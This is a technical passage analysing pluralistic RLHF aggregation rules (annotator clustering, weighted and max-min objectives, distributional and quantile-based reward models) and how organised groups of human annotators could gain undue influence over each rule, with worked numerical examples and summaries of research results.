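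In a harder test, the *MoPLEx* study by Li and colleagues found that the same method sorted only 27.2% of rankings correctly among four evaluation criteria, and 18.4% among 12 demographic profiles. Random guessing would get roughly 25% and 8%. Their test assigned each ranking to a cluster separately, without using the information that one person had produced several of them, so it doesn't contradict the result with 60 users. It suggests that clustering depends heavily on knowing who made which comparisons.

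Zhao, Piech and Xia (2016) proved in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models* that with $k$ clusters and at most $2k-1$ alternatives, two different mixtures can produce exactly the same distribution of rankings. The running example has two groups and three responses, so this result applies to it. Unless the developer links each person's answers, no amount of data is guaranteed to reveal the groups.

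A max-min objective ignores cluster size, but a weighted average needs a weight for each cluster. A faction can raise its own weight in at least three ways.

### Supplying more labels

The usual way to estimate a mixture weight is to count data. In the method of Li and colleagues, the weight of cluster $c$ after each iteration is

$$w_c = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \gamma_{i,c}$$

where $n$ is the number of rankings and $\gamma_{i,c}$ is the estimated probability that ranking $i$ came from cluster $c$. A group that supplies more rankings therefore gets more weight. If 20% of annotators label three times as much as everyone else, they hold $0.6/1.4$, or 43%, of the weight.

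In the running example, suppose everyone answers truthfully, but each of the smaller group's 45 members labels twice as many pairs as before. The group now supplies 90 of every 145 labels, which gives it a weight of 0.62. B scores 0.62, C scores 0.60 and A scores 0.38, so B wins. The smaller group's utility rises from 0.6 to 1, and the larger group's falls from 0.6 to 0.

This takes more effort than it would under pooling, where B wins once the smaller group has more than half of the labels, assuming annotators always pick the response they prefer. With separate reward models, the group needs more than 60%, because B also has to beat the compromise, C. The drift penalty would also keep the policy from always producing B. With $\beta$ at 0.05 and a reference model that gives the three responses equal probability, the policy would produce B about 60% of the time and C about 40%.

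Weighting clusters by the number of people in them stops a group from increasing its weight by labeling more, but not by opening duplicate accounts. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) come close to this weighting in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*. Their clustering objective averages over people, and their analysis assumes that everyone supplies the same number of comparisons. But the version they fit to data sums each person's log-probabilities without dividing by the number of comparisons, so people who label more would have more influence on the fit if the numbers differ.

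Counting people also doesn't stop a few members from taking over a cluster from inside. Suppose five of the smaller group's 45 members care about one narrow topic and agree with the rest of the group on everything else. If each of them labels ten times as many comparisons on that topic as each of the other 40, they supply 50 of every 90 labels on it. The algorithm still places them with the group because they agree on most things, but the cluster's reward model now leans their way on the topic, while the cluster's weight stays the same. Capping or averaging each person's labels within the cluster would prevent this.

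### Filling more clusters

A developer may prefer equal weights so that small groups have a voice. Some methods go partway towards this. According to Li and colleagues, the 2025 method MiCRo pulls its mixture weights towards a uniform value. With equal weights, a group can't gain weight by adding labels, but it can by occupying more than one cluster. A faction that fills two of three clusters holds two thirds of the weight. If the smaller group in the running example does this, B wins with a score of 0.67 against 0.60 for C.

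To fill two clusters, the faction has to make the algorithm split it. Its members can agree on the issue they care about and stage a disagreement about something else. For instance, half of them could always pick the longer answer and the other half the shorter one. A single reward model for all of them would give each answer a 50% chance and have a loss of $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, on every such comparison, while separate models for the two halves would have almost no loss.

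Honest annotators rarely disagree so consistently. If an honest group contains two equal halves, one picking the longer answer 75% of the time and the other 25%, giving each half its own model would reduce the loss by only 0.13 per comparison. The staged disagreement improves the fit about five times as much, so the faction can take the spare cluster from an honest group that supplies nearly five times as many comparisons. The faction gives up its influence over answer length, which it may not care about.

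*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) shows that standard RLHF is sensitive to near-copies of a response, and proposes giving less weight to responses that resemble others. As a defence, a developer could likewise give less weight to similar clusters. But similarity would be hard to measure, because the faction's two clusters would look quite different overall and would match only on the topic the faction cares about.

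If each group's weight is proportional to its number of annotators, a faction gains nothing by splitting, because its parts together have the same weight as before. The developer therefore has to choose between protecting small groups with equal weights and removing the benefit of posing as several groups.

### Answering more consistently

Even if outsiders set the weights, a group can gain influence through the size of its rewards. Under Bradley-Terry, the reward gap between two responses is the logarithm of the odds that the group picks one over the other. The next table shows how quickly the gap grows as that rate rises. Its last column gives the weight a group needs to outweigh a single opposing group that picks the other response 75% of the time.

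| How often the group picks its favourite | Reward gap | Weight needed to prevail |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.4 | 0.73 |
| 75% | 1.1 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 2.2 | 0.33 |
| 99% | 4.6 | 0.19 |

A group with a weight of 0.3 and 99% agreement contributes $0.3 \times 4.6 = 1.38$ to its side. An opposing group with a weight of 0.7 and 75% agreement contributes $0.7 \times 1.1 = 0.77$. If a faction's annotators always vote as the faction wants, the best-fitting reward gap is infinite, and only limiting the size of rewards or stopping training early keeps it finite.

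In the running example, the required change is fairly small. The smaller group can keep its weight of 0.45 and still get B if its members answer as though all their reward gaps were slightly more than 1.83 times as large. They would pick B over A in about 86% of comparisons instead of 73%, and B over C in 68% instead of 60%. Each member would still rank the responses in the same order.

A large reward gap can reflect consistent choices as well as strong preferences, so it doesn't show by itself that people care a lot. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the statistics behind the method, notes that annotators differ in expertise, attention and consistency as well as in values. Some models therefore include a separate number for how closely a person's choices follow the underlying reward. This helps when several annotators share the same reward, because comparing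 their choices shows who is more careful. It doesn't help between clusters that each have their own reward, because doubling a group's consistency has exactly the same effect on its predicted choices as doubling the strength of its preferences.

Disagreement within a cluster has the opposite effect. If three quarters of a cluster always pick A and one quarter always pick B, the fitted gap is 1.1, even if every member feels strongly. Honest annotators who disagree with each other therefore have less influence than a faction of the same size that votes together. Rescaling every group's rewards to a common range would limit the faction's advantage, as it does for a single annotator who exaggerates, but with the same drawback.

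### Choosing the number of clusters

The algorithm of Chakraborty and colleagues takes the number of clusters as an input. If that number is too low, some groups have to share a reward model. The algorithm chooses which groups share based on the best overall fit, so a small honest group can lose its own model. In the following invented example, annotators answer two kinds of question equally often, and the percentages show how often they pick the first of two responses.

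| Group | Annotators | Question 1 | Question 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 80 | 75% | 75% |
| Honest minority | 10 | 25% | 75% |
| Faction | 4 | 75% | 1% |

If the developer allows only two clusters, two of these groups must share a reward model. With one comparison per annotator on each question, the total loss rises by 4.8 if the minority joins the majority, by 5.0 if the faction joins the majority, and by 5.3 if the minority and the faction share a model. The best fit therefore merges the ten honest minority annotators with the majority and gives the four faction members their own model. The merged model predicts that people pick the first response to question 1 about 69% of the time, but the minority picks it 25% of the time.

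The faction takes the minority's place in the mixture because its members answer consistently. If they picked the first response to question 2 in 25% of cases instead of 1%, the minority would keep its own model. Even a consistent faction might not displace the minority, because expectation-maximization can settle on a solution that is better than those near its starting point but not the best overall. But a developer who ran the algorithm several times and kept the best fit would choose the solution that favours the faction. A max-min objective applied afterwards couldn't protect the minority, because the minority would no longer appear as a group.

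*Robust Mixture Learning when Outliers Overwhelm Small Groups* (2024) studies a related problem in ordinary numerical data, where false points may be as numerous as the smallest real group. The false points can then form clusters that are indistinguishable from small real groups. An algorithm that returns only as many clusters as there are real groups may therefore miss some of the small ones, so the paper proposes returning a longer list. For reward models, the longer list would include the honest minority but also the faction's cluster. If all clusters count equally, each false cluster has as much weight as a real group.

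More clusters also mean less data for each. Park and colleagues derive an error bound that reflects this tradeoff. As the number of clusters grows, one part of the bound rises because each reward model becomes harder to estimate, while another part falls because the people in each cluster become more alike. The first part shrinks as each person supplies more comparisons, but not as more people join. A developer who wants many clusters therefore needs long, expensive sessions with each annotator, and can't replace them by recruiting more annotators.

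Some methods determine the number of clusters from the data. *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* (2026) learns the number while assigning annotators to clusters. *Offline Clustering of Preference Learning with Active-data Augmentation* (2025) uses a threshold that controls when two users count as connected. With a threshold, the number of clusters isn't fixed, so a faction can't displace a small group by taking its cluster. But it can create a new cluster whenever its members' answers differ enough, so a threshold works better with weights based on headcount than with equal weights.

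A developer can also add clusters until the fit stops improving. Li and colleagues found no significant gain beyond 12 clusters in data with 12 profiles. This check is less reliable when someone has a stake in the number of clusters, because adding a cluster for a staged disagreement improves the fit just as adding one for a real disagreement does.

### Where newer methods get their weights

MPO, the method of Wang and colleagues, trains a separate policy for each set of preferences and then mixes the finished policies:

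$$\pi(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \prod_k \pi_k(y \mid x)^{w_k}$$

The designer either chooses the weights in advance or lets an algorithm calculate them for a max-min objective, starting from equal weights. Neither procedure counts labels or people, so supplying more labels doesn't directly raise a group's weight. A group might raise its total weight by splitting into several clusters, if the designer creates one policy per cluster and weights the policies equally.

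Labeling consistently still increases a group's influence under MPO, because it widens the gaps between the group's rewards for different responses. MPO normalizes each group's rewards by subtracting an amount that depends on the prompt, which corrects a group whose rewards are all too low but leaves these gaps unchanged. A group with larger gaps gets a more extreme policy, and multiplying the groups' policies together gives extreme ones a lot of influence, so a group with a modest weight can come close to vetoing a response. For example, if a group's policy gives a response a probability of one in a million and the group's weight is 0.3, that factor alone multiplies the response's share by about 0.016.

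*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) fits a small set of shared reward functions and describes each annotator as a blend of them, with proportions that add up to one, rather than assigning people to clusters. Annotators may be selected for a simulated jury, so their influence depends largely on who gets onto it. The proportions also limit exaggeration somewhat, because no annotator's reward gap can exceed the largest gap among the shared functions. A large faction could still affect those functions, since the method fits them to everyone's comparisons.

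Another approach sets the weights to match the observed disagreement among annotators. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) look for a set of reward models such that, for every pair of responses, the combined weight of the models that prefer one response equals the share of annotators who prefer it. They add one model at a time, train it on the disagreement that the earlier models don't account for, and recalculate all the weights. On four datasets, three of them with human annotators, two to four models together matched the annotators' disagreement better than any single reward model that always takes one side. The improvement tapered off at around six models.

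Only which response each reward model prefers matters here, not the size of its reward gap, so consistency helps a faction much less. In the earlier case, with 0.3 of annotators at 99% consistency and 0.7 at 75%, the smaller faction's response gets 47% of the picks. It would get 40% if both sides were at 75%, so the faction gains seven points but not a majority. Extra labels still help because they change the recorded shares.

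Halpern and colleagues suggest several ways to use the resulting policies. One is to pick a policy at random for each request, according to its weight, so that a faction gains influence gradually. If the smaller group in the running example doubles its labels, B's share of the answers could rise from 45% to 62%, but A wouldn't disappear. The drawback is that neither group's own model would produce C, the compromise that both groups prefer to a coin flip between A and B.

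The method doesn't use annotators' identities, and many different sets of models can match the same pairwise shares. In the running example, one solution gives a weight of 0.55 to the larger group's ranking and 0.45 to the smaller group's. Another gives 0.10 to the larger group's ranking, 0.45 to the ranking C > A > B, and 0.45 to B > A > C. Both reproduce every pairwise share exactly, but in the second, A comes first in only 10% of the mixture, although 55% of the annotators rank it first. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that matching pairs doesn't guarantee the right share of first choices. The weights can therefore be read as describing pairwise disagreement, but not as the sizes of real groups.

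They also prove that a developer can remove reward models that disagree unusually often with the population without losing much accuracy. Here "unusually often" means more than twice as often as the best possible model, with some further allowance for error. This offers limited protection against factions. In MultiPref, one of the human datasets, an average of 63% of annotators sided with the majority on each pair. A model that always chose the majority's answer would disagree with 37% of annotators, and one that always chose the minority's answer would disagree with 63%. That is only 1.7 times as often, so the rule would remove nothing. On data with more agreement it could remove something, but it could not distinguish a faction from an honest minority with the same answers.

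Research on false labels mostly addresses a different problem. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) observes that work on training from a fixed dataset has focused on random errors rather than deliberate attacks. It proposes methods that tolerate a limited number of flipped labels. These methods assume that each comparison has a correct label, which is reasonable for sabotage but not for a question on which honest groups disagree.

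The developer can avoid weights by giving each cluster its own policy, as Park and colleagues do in the personalized version of their method. A faction that inflates its numbers then mostly changes the answers its own members receive. But the developer has to train and run several models, and the number of clusters still matters. In the example with 94 annotators, the ten honest dissenters would receive the majority's policy.

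## Distributional reward models and lower-quantile rules

Distributional reward models record disagreement without sorting annotators into groups. Under a lower-quantile rule, the developer chooses how many annotators must object for a response to score low, and an organized group can try to reach that number.

### Predicting a spread of values

In the mean-and-variance version of their method, Siththaranjan and colleagues describe the values for a response $y$ by a bell curve with mean $\mu(y)$ and standard deviation $s(y)$. The predicted chance that an annotator picks $y$ over $y'$ is the chance that a random draw from the first curve exceeds a random draw from the second:

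$$P(y \succ y') = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu(y) - \mu(y')}{\sqrt{s(y)^2 + s(y')^2}}\right)$$

$\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. A bell curve has only one peak, so it describes two opposed camps poorly. The categorical version instead assigns probabilities to ten evenly spaced values between 0 and 1. It calculates the chance of a pick in the same way, counting a tie as half.

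To detect disagreement across a whole dataset, Siththaranjan and colleagues compare the variation between responses with the variation between annotators:

$$r^2 = \frac{\mathrm{Var}[\mu(y)]}{\mathrm{Var}[\mu(y)] + \mathbb{E}[s(y)^2]}$$

An $r^2$ near 1 means that annotators largely agree. In the running example, A, B and C have means of 0.55, 0.45 and 0.60. The variance among annotators is about 0.25 for A and for B, and zero for C, so $r^2$ is about 0.02 and nearly all the variation comes from differences among annotators. For a single response, a large $s(y)$ is the warning sign.

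Their main experiment, from 2023, used the Anthropic data described earlier, which mixes two labeling objectives, helpfulness and harmlessness. In the original data, the prompts revealed the objective because most prompts in the harmlessness half were attempts to provoke harmful behaviour. The researchers therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data with the opposite objective. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on the resulting data and tested it on 187 pairs of answers to jailbreak prompts, each with one safe and one harmful answer.

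| Reward model | Harmful answer scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean-and-variance, scored by mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean-and-variance, scored by 1% quantile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, scored by mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, scored by 1% quantile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Both distributional models did worse than the standard model when scored by their means, but better when scored by their 1% quantiles. With the quantile, the categorical model avoided about 22 more harmful answers out of 187 than the standard model did. The mean-and-variance model avoided only about nine more, which could be chance. The researchers compared scores but did not train a policy.

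The $r^2$ measure was also lower when the data mixed objectives. In the mean-and-variance version, it was 0.89 for helpfulness alone, 0.77 for harmlessness alone and 0.53 for the combined data. In the categorical version, the values were 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Because 0.53 came from the combined data in one version and from harmlessness alone in the other, a developer would need a comparable dataset with a known level of agreement to interpret it.

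The experiment provides little evidence about small groups of people because the harmlessness labels made up about half of the data. In principle, a much higher quantile would also have picked up the objection. The experiment did not test whether a 1% rule can protect 1% of annotators.

### What anonymous comparisons leave open

A lower-quantile rule depends on the bottom of the predicted spread, which anonymous comparisons measure badly. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) prove that multiplying all the means and standard deviations of the bell-curve model by the same positive number leaves every predicted pick unchanged. Adding a constant to all the means also leaves the picks unchanged. Neither change affects which response has the best lower quantile. But scaling up the rewards makes them count for more against the drift penalty, and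 either change can alter which responses are rejected by a fixed cut-off, such as a 1% quantile below 0.2.

With only a few responses, even the winner can be undetermined. Suppose the annotators in the running example always pick the response they prefer, so that A beats B, A beats C and C beats B, each in 55% of comparisons. With suitably chosen means, each row below reproduces all three shares to within 0.1 percentage points.

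| Standard deviation of A | Of B | Of C | Best 1% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1 | 0.01 | A |
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.01 | B |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.001 | C |

These fits all match the comparisons equally well, so details of the training procedure would determine which response wins. A real reward model shares its parameters across many prompts, which rules out some fits, but the remaining ones aren't necessarily closer to the true spread.

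The remedy that Fang and colleagues propose is to collect two coarse labels for each response, which record whether its value clears a low bar $\tau_1$ and a high bar $\tau_2$. If $z_1$ and $z_2$ are the points at which $\Phi$ equals the shares of annotators who say yes, then

$$s = \frac{\tau_2 - \tau_1}{z_1 - z_2}, \qquad \mu = \tau_1 + s\,z_1$$

For example, if 84% place a response above 0.3 and 16% place it above 0.7, then $z_1$ is about 1 and $z_2$ about −1, so the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation 0.2. Existing preference datasets mostly lack such labels, so Fang and colleagues took theirs from other reward models and language models acting as judges. A faction of annotators can't alter those labels, but those models then determine how strong the annotators' disagreement appears. If annotators supplied the labels themselves, a faction could place any response it disliked below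 the low bar.

An even split can also arise because annotators form two firm camps, because everyone is unsure and might answer differently next time, or because people have no preference and choose only because the interface makes them. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that anonymous forced choices cannot distinguish these cases. An option to abstain identifies the people without a preference. Asking each annotator the same question twice makes it possible to measure lasting disagreement, which equals twice the gap between how often two annotators disagree and how often one annotator contradicts themselves.

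In the running example, if annotators choose with Bradley-Terry probabilities, two random annotators disagree about A and B in 50% of cases, and one annotator contradicts themselves in 39%. Lasting disagreement is then about 0.21 on a 0-to-1 scale. It would be 0.99 if all annotators always voted for their own group's preferred answer. Repeating questions therefore helps identify careless annotators, but a disciplined faction easily passes the check and looks like a group with deep convictions. Saravanan and colleagues tested their method only on synthetic data.

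Ratings from several people per response give more direct evidence. In *Diffusion Reward Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) examined a dataset in which annotators rated responses from 0 to 4. The helpfulness ratings differed by at least two points for 43% of the responses, and 24% had both low and high ratings. Their model generates many possible ratings for each response, so it can represent a distribution of any shape. Its predicted ratings formed separate peaks for 63% of the responses with both low and high ratings, but also for 38% of those whose ratings differed by at most one point. A rule that penalizes spread in the model's predictions would therefore sometimes penalize responses on which people nearly agree.

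The same study tried a mild form of risk aversion that scores each response by its mean minus 0.4 standard deviations. For a bell curve, this is the 34% quantile. This penalty improved the choice of the best answer in every test, but by less than 0.4 percentage points. The tests measured accuracy on benchmarks, so they don't show whether the penalty protects minorities.

### How many false reports it takes

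Statisticians measure the robustness of a statistic by its breakdown point, the smallest share of false reports that can move it arbitrarily far. If values are unbounded, a single false report can move a mean arbitrarily far, so the mean's breakdown point in a large sample is practically zero. If scores are bounded, a faction with a share $f$ of the annotators can move the mean by at most $f$ times the range.

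A faction acting alone can pull the $\alpha$-quantile to the bottom of the scale only if its share $f$ is at least $\alpha$, and can push it to the top only if $f$ exceeds $1-\alpha$. The breakdown point is therefore the smaller of $\alpha$ and $1-\alpha$, and the median has the highest, one half.

Suppose that in the running example, 10% of all annotators, all from the larger group, report a score of 0 for C instead of 0.6. The table assumes that the reward model reproduces the reported scores exactly.

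| Rule | A | B | C, honest reports | C, false reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| 5% quantile | 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 20% quantile | 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Median | 1 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The false reports make A win under the mean, and nine annotators in 100 would have been enough. The 20% quantile doesn't change. The median picks A even without misreporting, because 55% of annotators value A at 1. The median resists false reports from a minority, but it also lets a bare majority override everyone else. The median rule of Kleine Buening and colleagues works on annotators' reward parameters instead and has different properties.

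Under the 5% quantile, the faction has vetoed C but hasn't secured A. All three responses now score 0, so the drift penalty leaves the policy at the reference model. If that model produces each response a third of the time, the larger group's utility drops from 0.60 to 0.53, and the veto backfires. The veto raises the group's utility only if the reference model produces A more than 1.5 times as often as B. A breakdown point measures how much false reports can change the result, even though the change may hurt the faction making them.

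The sharp threshold also disappears if the developer uses a bell curve. Its 1% quantile is $\mu - 2.33\,s$, and every false report changes both terms. Suppose there is a fourth response D, another balanced answer that all annotators value at 0.5, and a few annotators want D to win for private reasons. The next table gives the number of annotators per 1,000 who must report a value of 0 for C before C loses its lead, assuming that the bell curve has the same mean and standard deviation as the reports.

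| Rule | C against A | C against D |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 84 | 167 |
| Mean minus 0.4 standard deviations | 244 | 67 |
| Exact 20% quantile | 200 (tie) | 200 |
| Exact 1% quantile | 10 (tie) | 10 |
| 1% quantile of a bell curve | not possible | 5 |

Penalizing spread makes C harder to beat with a divisive response such as A, which also incurs a large penalty. Even if the whole larger group reported C at 0, A would not overtake it under the bell curve. But the penalty also makes C far easier to beat with a response that nobody objects to. Five annotators in 1,000 could replace C with a slightly worse compromise while lowering C's mean by only 0.003.

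### One threshold for protection and veto

A developer who wants to protect a minority of 10% has to set $\alpha$ at 0.10 or lower, but then any faction of 10% can block a response that everyone else likes. If a tenth of the annotators give C a score of 0, the reward model receives the same data whether or not they are honest, so the 5% quantile rejects C in both cases and the 20% quantile keeps it in both. No choice of $\alpha$ can therefore protect an honest minority without letting a dishonest faction of the same size block responses.

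A faction can also be smaller if other annotators honestly dislike the same response. If 3% of annotators truly find C worthless, a faction of 2% is enough to veto it at the 5% level. With a very low threshold, such as 1%, a hundred separate factions could each block a different response, leaving the policy with only the responses that none of them blocked.

The number of ratings per response also matters. With ten ratings, every quantile from 10% down is the lowest rating, so one person can veto a response. A reward model that learns from similar responses will weaken that veto, but its predictions about the tail then depend on very few people's ratings. Wang and colleagues criticize an earlier model that predicts quantiles directly because its estimates are unstable in the tails.

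A lower-quantile rule therefore suits a developer who has outside reasons to think that factions are smaller than the minorities that need protection. For instance, if identity checks and careful recruitment keep any organized group below 3%, and honest objections to ordinary responses stay below 2%, a threshold just above 5% protects larger minorities and prevents the faction from vetoing responses. A developer who collects ratings on an open website can't assume that factions will stay this small.

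### Matching the spread of opinion

Some methods train the model to reproduce the range of opinion in its answers rather than look for a single best response. *Group Preference Optimization* (2023) compares a model's probabilities over the possible answers to a question with the distribution of opinions in a human group. In *No Preference Left Behind*, Yao, Cai and colleagues (2024) estimate how common different beliefs are within a group and train the model on the preferences that go with each belief. Halpern and colleagues suggest sampling from several policies according to their weights, which has a similar aim.

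Under exact matching, a faction's share of the outputs equals its apparent share of the annotators. In the running example, eleven duplicate accounts would give the smaller group a majority, but if the policy matches first choices, they raise B's share of the answers only from 45% to about 50%.

Annotators gain nothing here by misreporting their favourite. Each one in effect controls an equal share of the outputs and does best by assigning it to the response they like most. The policy therefore never gives C, although both groups would prefer it to this mix. The groups could agree to name C as their favourite, but either would then gain by breaking the agreement. If the larger group went back to naming A while the smaller group still named C, the larger group's utility would rise from 0.60 to 0.82.

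*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) relaxes exact matching and turns the idea into two formal requirements. Let $w_k$ be the population share of group $k$, and $\pi(y_k)$ the probability that the policy gives that group's favoured response. The first requirement is a floor, which keeps $\pi(y_k)$ at or above some fraction of $w_k$. The other limits what the group can obtain by misreporting its preferences:

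$$\pi(y_k) \le \gamma_1 w_k + \gamma_2, \qquad \gamma_1 + \gamma_2 = 1$$

How much this limits a faction depends on $\gamma_1$. A group of 10% could make its response at most 19% of the outputs if $\gamma_1$ is 0.9, but as much as 55% if it is 0.5. Duplicate accounts would raise both the lower and upper bounds on that share, because they make the group appear larger.

Matching also guarantees small factions an influence they lack under other rules. If 1% of annotators favour a dangerous answer that everyone else rejects, averaging would almost never produce it, but exact matching would give it to one user in 100. Halpern and colleagues recommend sampling policies by weight mainly for creative work such as stories and images, and they expect separate safety constraints to apply even there.

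## Max-min objectives: gaining by exaggerating dissatisfaction

Extra accounts and labels help a faction under most of the rules described so far. They do very little under a max-min objective, which depends only on how well the worst-off group is served, whatever its size. To gain influence under this objective, a faction has to appear badly served, which it can do by answering falsely.

### The training loop

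Chakraborty and colleagues take the max-min objective from an egalitarian principle in Amartya Sen's work on social choice, that a society should maximize the utility of its worst-off member.

Training starts once the clustering algorithm has produced a reward model for each group. It then repeats three steps:

1. Estimate the average reward that each group gets from the current policy.
2. Pick the group with the lowest average.
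3. Update the policy to raise that group's reward, minus the drift penalty. The update uses proximal policy optimization, a common reinforcement learning algorithm that changes the policy only a little at a time.

Each update serves a single group, but repeated updates can still lead to a compromise. Suppose the policy in the running example starts with equal probabilities for A, B and C, so that both groups get 0.53. The simplest update raises or lowers a response's score in proportion to its current probability and to how far its value is above or below the group's average. A step for the smaller group changes the scores of A, B and C by −0.18, +0.16 and +0.02, multiplied by the step size. The policy now favours B, which leaves the larger group worst off, so the next step makes roughly the same changes with A and B swapped. Together the two steps lower A and B by about 0.02 each and raise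 C by about 0.04. After many pairs of steps, the policy settles on C.

Wang and colleagues, whose MPO method mixes finished policies, show that the objective is also a weighted average in disguise:

$$\max_\pi \min_k \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r_k(x,y)] \;=\; \min_\lambda \max_\pi \sum_k \lambda_k\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r_k(x,y)]$$

The same drift penalty belongs on both sides, and the weights $\lambda_k$ are non-negative and sum to one. They take the values that make the best achievable total as small as possible, which shifts weight towards groups that the policy serves badly. Population shares are not in the formula, so duplicate accounts don't change the weights as long as the group's reward model stays the same. But if the group reports different rewards, the weights can change a lot.

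### Results with honest annotators

In their 2024 experiments, Chakraborty and colleagues used GPT-4 to play the annotators and judge the answers, and they trained max-min policies for all three pairs of groups. The table compares these policies with ones trained on a single pooled reward model. Each figure is a win rate in percent against the base model, judged by one group's preferences. Group 1 is the majority in the 10:1 data.

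| Pair | Group | Max-min | Pooled, 1:1 | Pooled, 10:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 57.5 | 56.0 | 55.1 |
| First | 2 | 60.0 | 52.0 | 45.1 |
| Second | 1 | 54.5 | 53.7 | 54.0 |
| Second | 2 | 56.0 | 54.0 | 46.0 |
| Third | 1 | 57.8 | 55.9 | 56.0 |
| Third | 2 | 55.6 | 52.6 | 45.0 |

The contrast between 60.0 and 45.1 in the first pair probably overstates the rule's benefit. Chakraborty and colleagues seem to have trained the max-min policies on evenly split users, so the fairer comparison is with the pooled model at 1:1. In that comparison, Group 2 gains 8 points in the first pair and only 2 or 3 in the others, which could be chance in a test with 50 prompts. Group 1 also does slightly better under max-min in every pair, so the table shows no sign that protecting one group harmed the other.

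All the simulated annotators answered honestly, so the experiment provides some evidence about whether max-min helps an honest group, but it didn't test what happens when a group lies.

*SharedRep-RLHF* measured how much a small group loses when it supplies too little data for an accurate reward model. Its simulated majority wanted short film reviews, while the minority wanted positive ones and cared less about length. When the minority supplied 20% of the data, its average score under max-min was 0.673. The score fell to 0.647 at 10%, 0.628 at 5% and 0.590 at 1%. A max-min policy trained on the true rewards scored 0.808. Results were more erratic in a second test with maths problems, where the minority scored 0.239 with 1% of the data and 0.137 with 5%, compared with 0.415 when the true rewards were used.

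The loop also needs enough data to identify the worst-off group. *SharedRep-RLHF* derives a sufficient number of comparisons for this. In the easier of its two cases, halving the gap between the worst-off group and the next one multiplies that number by 16. A small faction therefore faces a practical obstacle separate from the objective, because it must supply enough complaints for the reward model to learn them accurately.

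Maximizing the lowest group score during training doesn't always produce the highest minimum. *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) compared several ways for a central server to combine scores from separate groups. In one test, taking the minimum, which is meant to help the worst-served group, left that group with an alignment score of about 0.28, despite a nearly perfect fairness index of about 0.99. An adaptive rule raised the lowest score slightly, to 0.31, with a fairness index of 0.97.

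*SharedRep-RLHF* calls Chakraborty and colleagues' method the de facto framework for treating diverse preferences fairly, which describes its standing among researchers. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists it with several other alternatives to pooling and warns that some of this work remains "preprint-level rather than settled practice".

### A proof that lying can pay

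Kleine Buening and colleagues use a small example to prove that the rule is not strategyproof. It has two annotators, each counted as a group of one, and two responses, $a$ with features $(1/2, 1/2)$ and $b$ with features $(3/4, 0)$. Each annotator's reward is a weighted sum of the two features. Annotator 1's true weights are $(1, 0)$ and annotator 2's are $(1/2, 1/2)$, but annotator 1 can lie by answering as though the weights were $(1, -1)$.

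| | Response $a$ | Response $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1, true value | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| Annotator 2, true value | 1/2 | 3/8 |
| Annotator 1, false report | 0 | 3/4 |

If both annotators report honestly, the lower of the two values is 1/2 for $a$ and 3/8 for $b$, so the rule picks $a$. If annotator 1 instead reports a value of 0 for $a$, the lower value for $a$ drops to 0 and the rule picks $b$. Annotator 1's true utility rises from 1/2 to 3/4, and annotator 2's falls from 1/2 to 3/8. Annotator 1 only has to understate the value of $a$, not overstate the value of $b$.

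The proof assumes perfect reward models, no drift penalty and a policy that always gives the same response. If the policy may randomize, lying still helps, but by less. The rule then mixes the two responses to make the reported utilities equal, giving $a$ with probability 3/7. Annotator 1's true utility is then 9/14 (about 0.64), and annotator 2's is 3/7 (about 0.43).

The lie raises the sum of the two utilities from 1 to 1.125 without randomization and to about 1.07 with it. A developer who wanted the highest total would not object to this lie, but it clearly fails by the max-min standard because the person who ends up worst off has less than before.

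The proof shows that there is at least one situation in which a lie benefits the liar. For max-min, Kleine Buening and colleagues do not work out how large such gains can be or how much damage they do.

### How far a group can exaggerate

In the running example, honest reports lead to C, the compromise, and to 0.6 for each group. Now suppose the smaller group reports a lower value $c$ for C and keeps its reports for A and B at 0 and 1. With C as the only response, the smaller group would appear to get $c$ while the larger gets 0.6. The training loop therefore keeps updating the policy for the smaller group, adding B until the two utilities match:

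$$0.6\,p_C = (1 - p_C) + c\,p_C \quad\Rightarrow\quad p_C = \frac{1}{1.6 - c}$$

The left side is the larger group's utility, and the right side is the smaller group's reported utility. The next table shows what the two groups actually get.

| Reported value of C | Policy | Smaller group | Larger group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | C 83%, A 17% | 0.500 | 0.667 |
| 0.60 (honest) | C 100% | 0.600 | 0.600 |
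| 0.50 | C 91%, B 9% | 0.636 | 0.545 |
| 0.45 | C 87%, B 13% | 0.652 | 0.522 |
| 0.41 | C 84%, B 16% | 0.664 | 0.504 |
| Below 0.40 | A 50%, B 50% | 0.500 | 0.500 |

A report of 0.45 raises the smaller group's utility from 0.6 to 0.652. Under a weighted average of the groups' rewards, the same report would have made A win and left the smaller group with nothing. A faction therefore has to know which rule the developer uses, because exaggeration that helps it under one rule can badly hurt it under another. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* describes annotators as strategic once they understand the rule. Under max-min, the direction of the best lie is not hard to work out, but its size is harder to determine.

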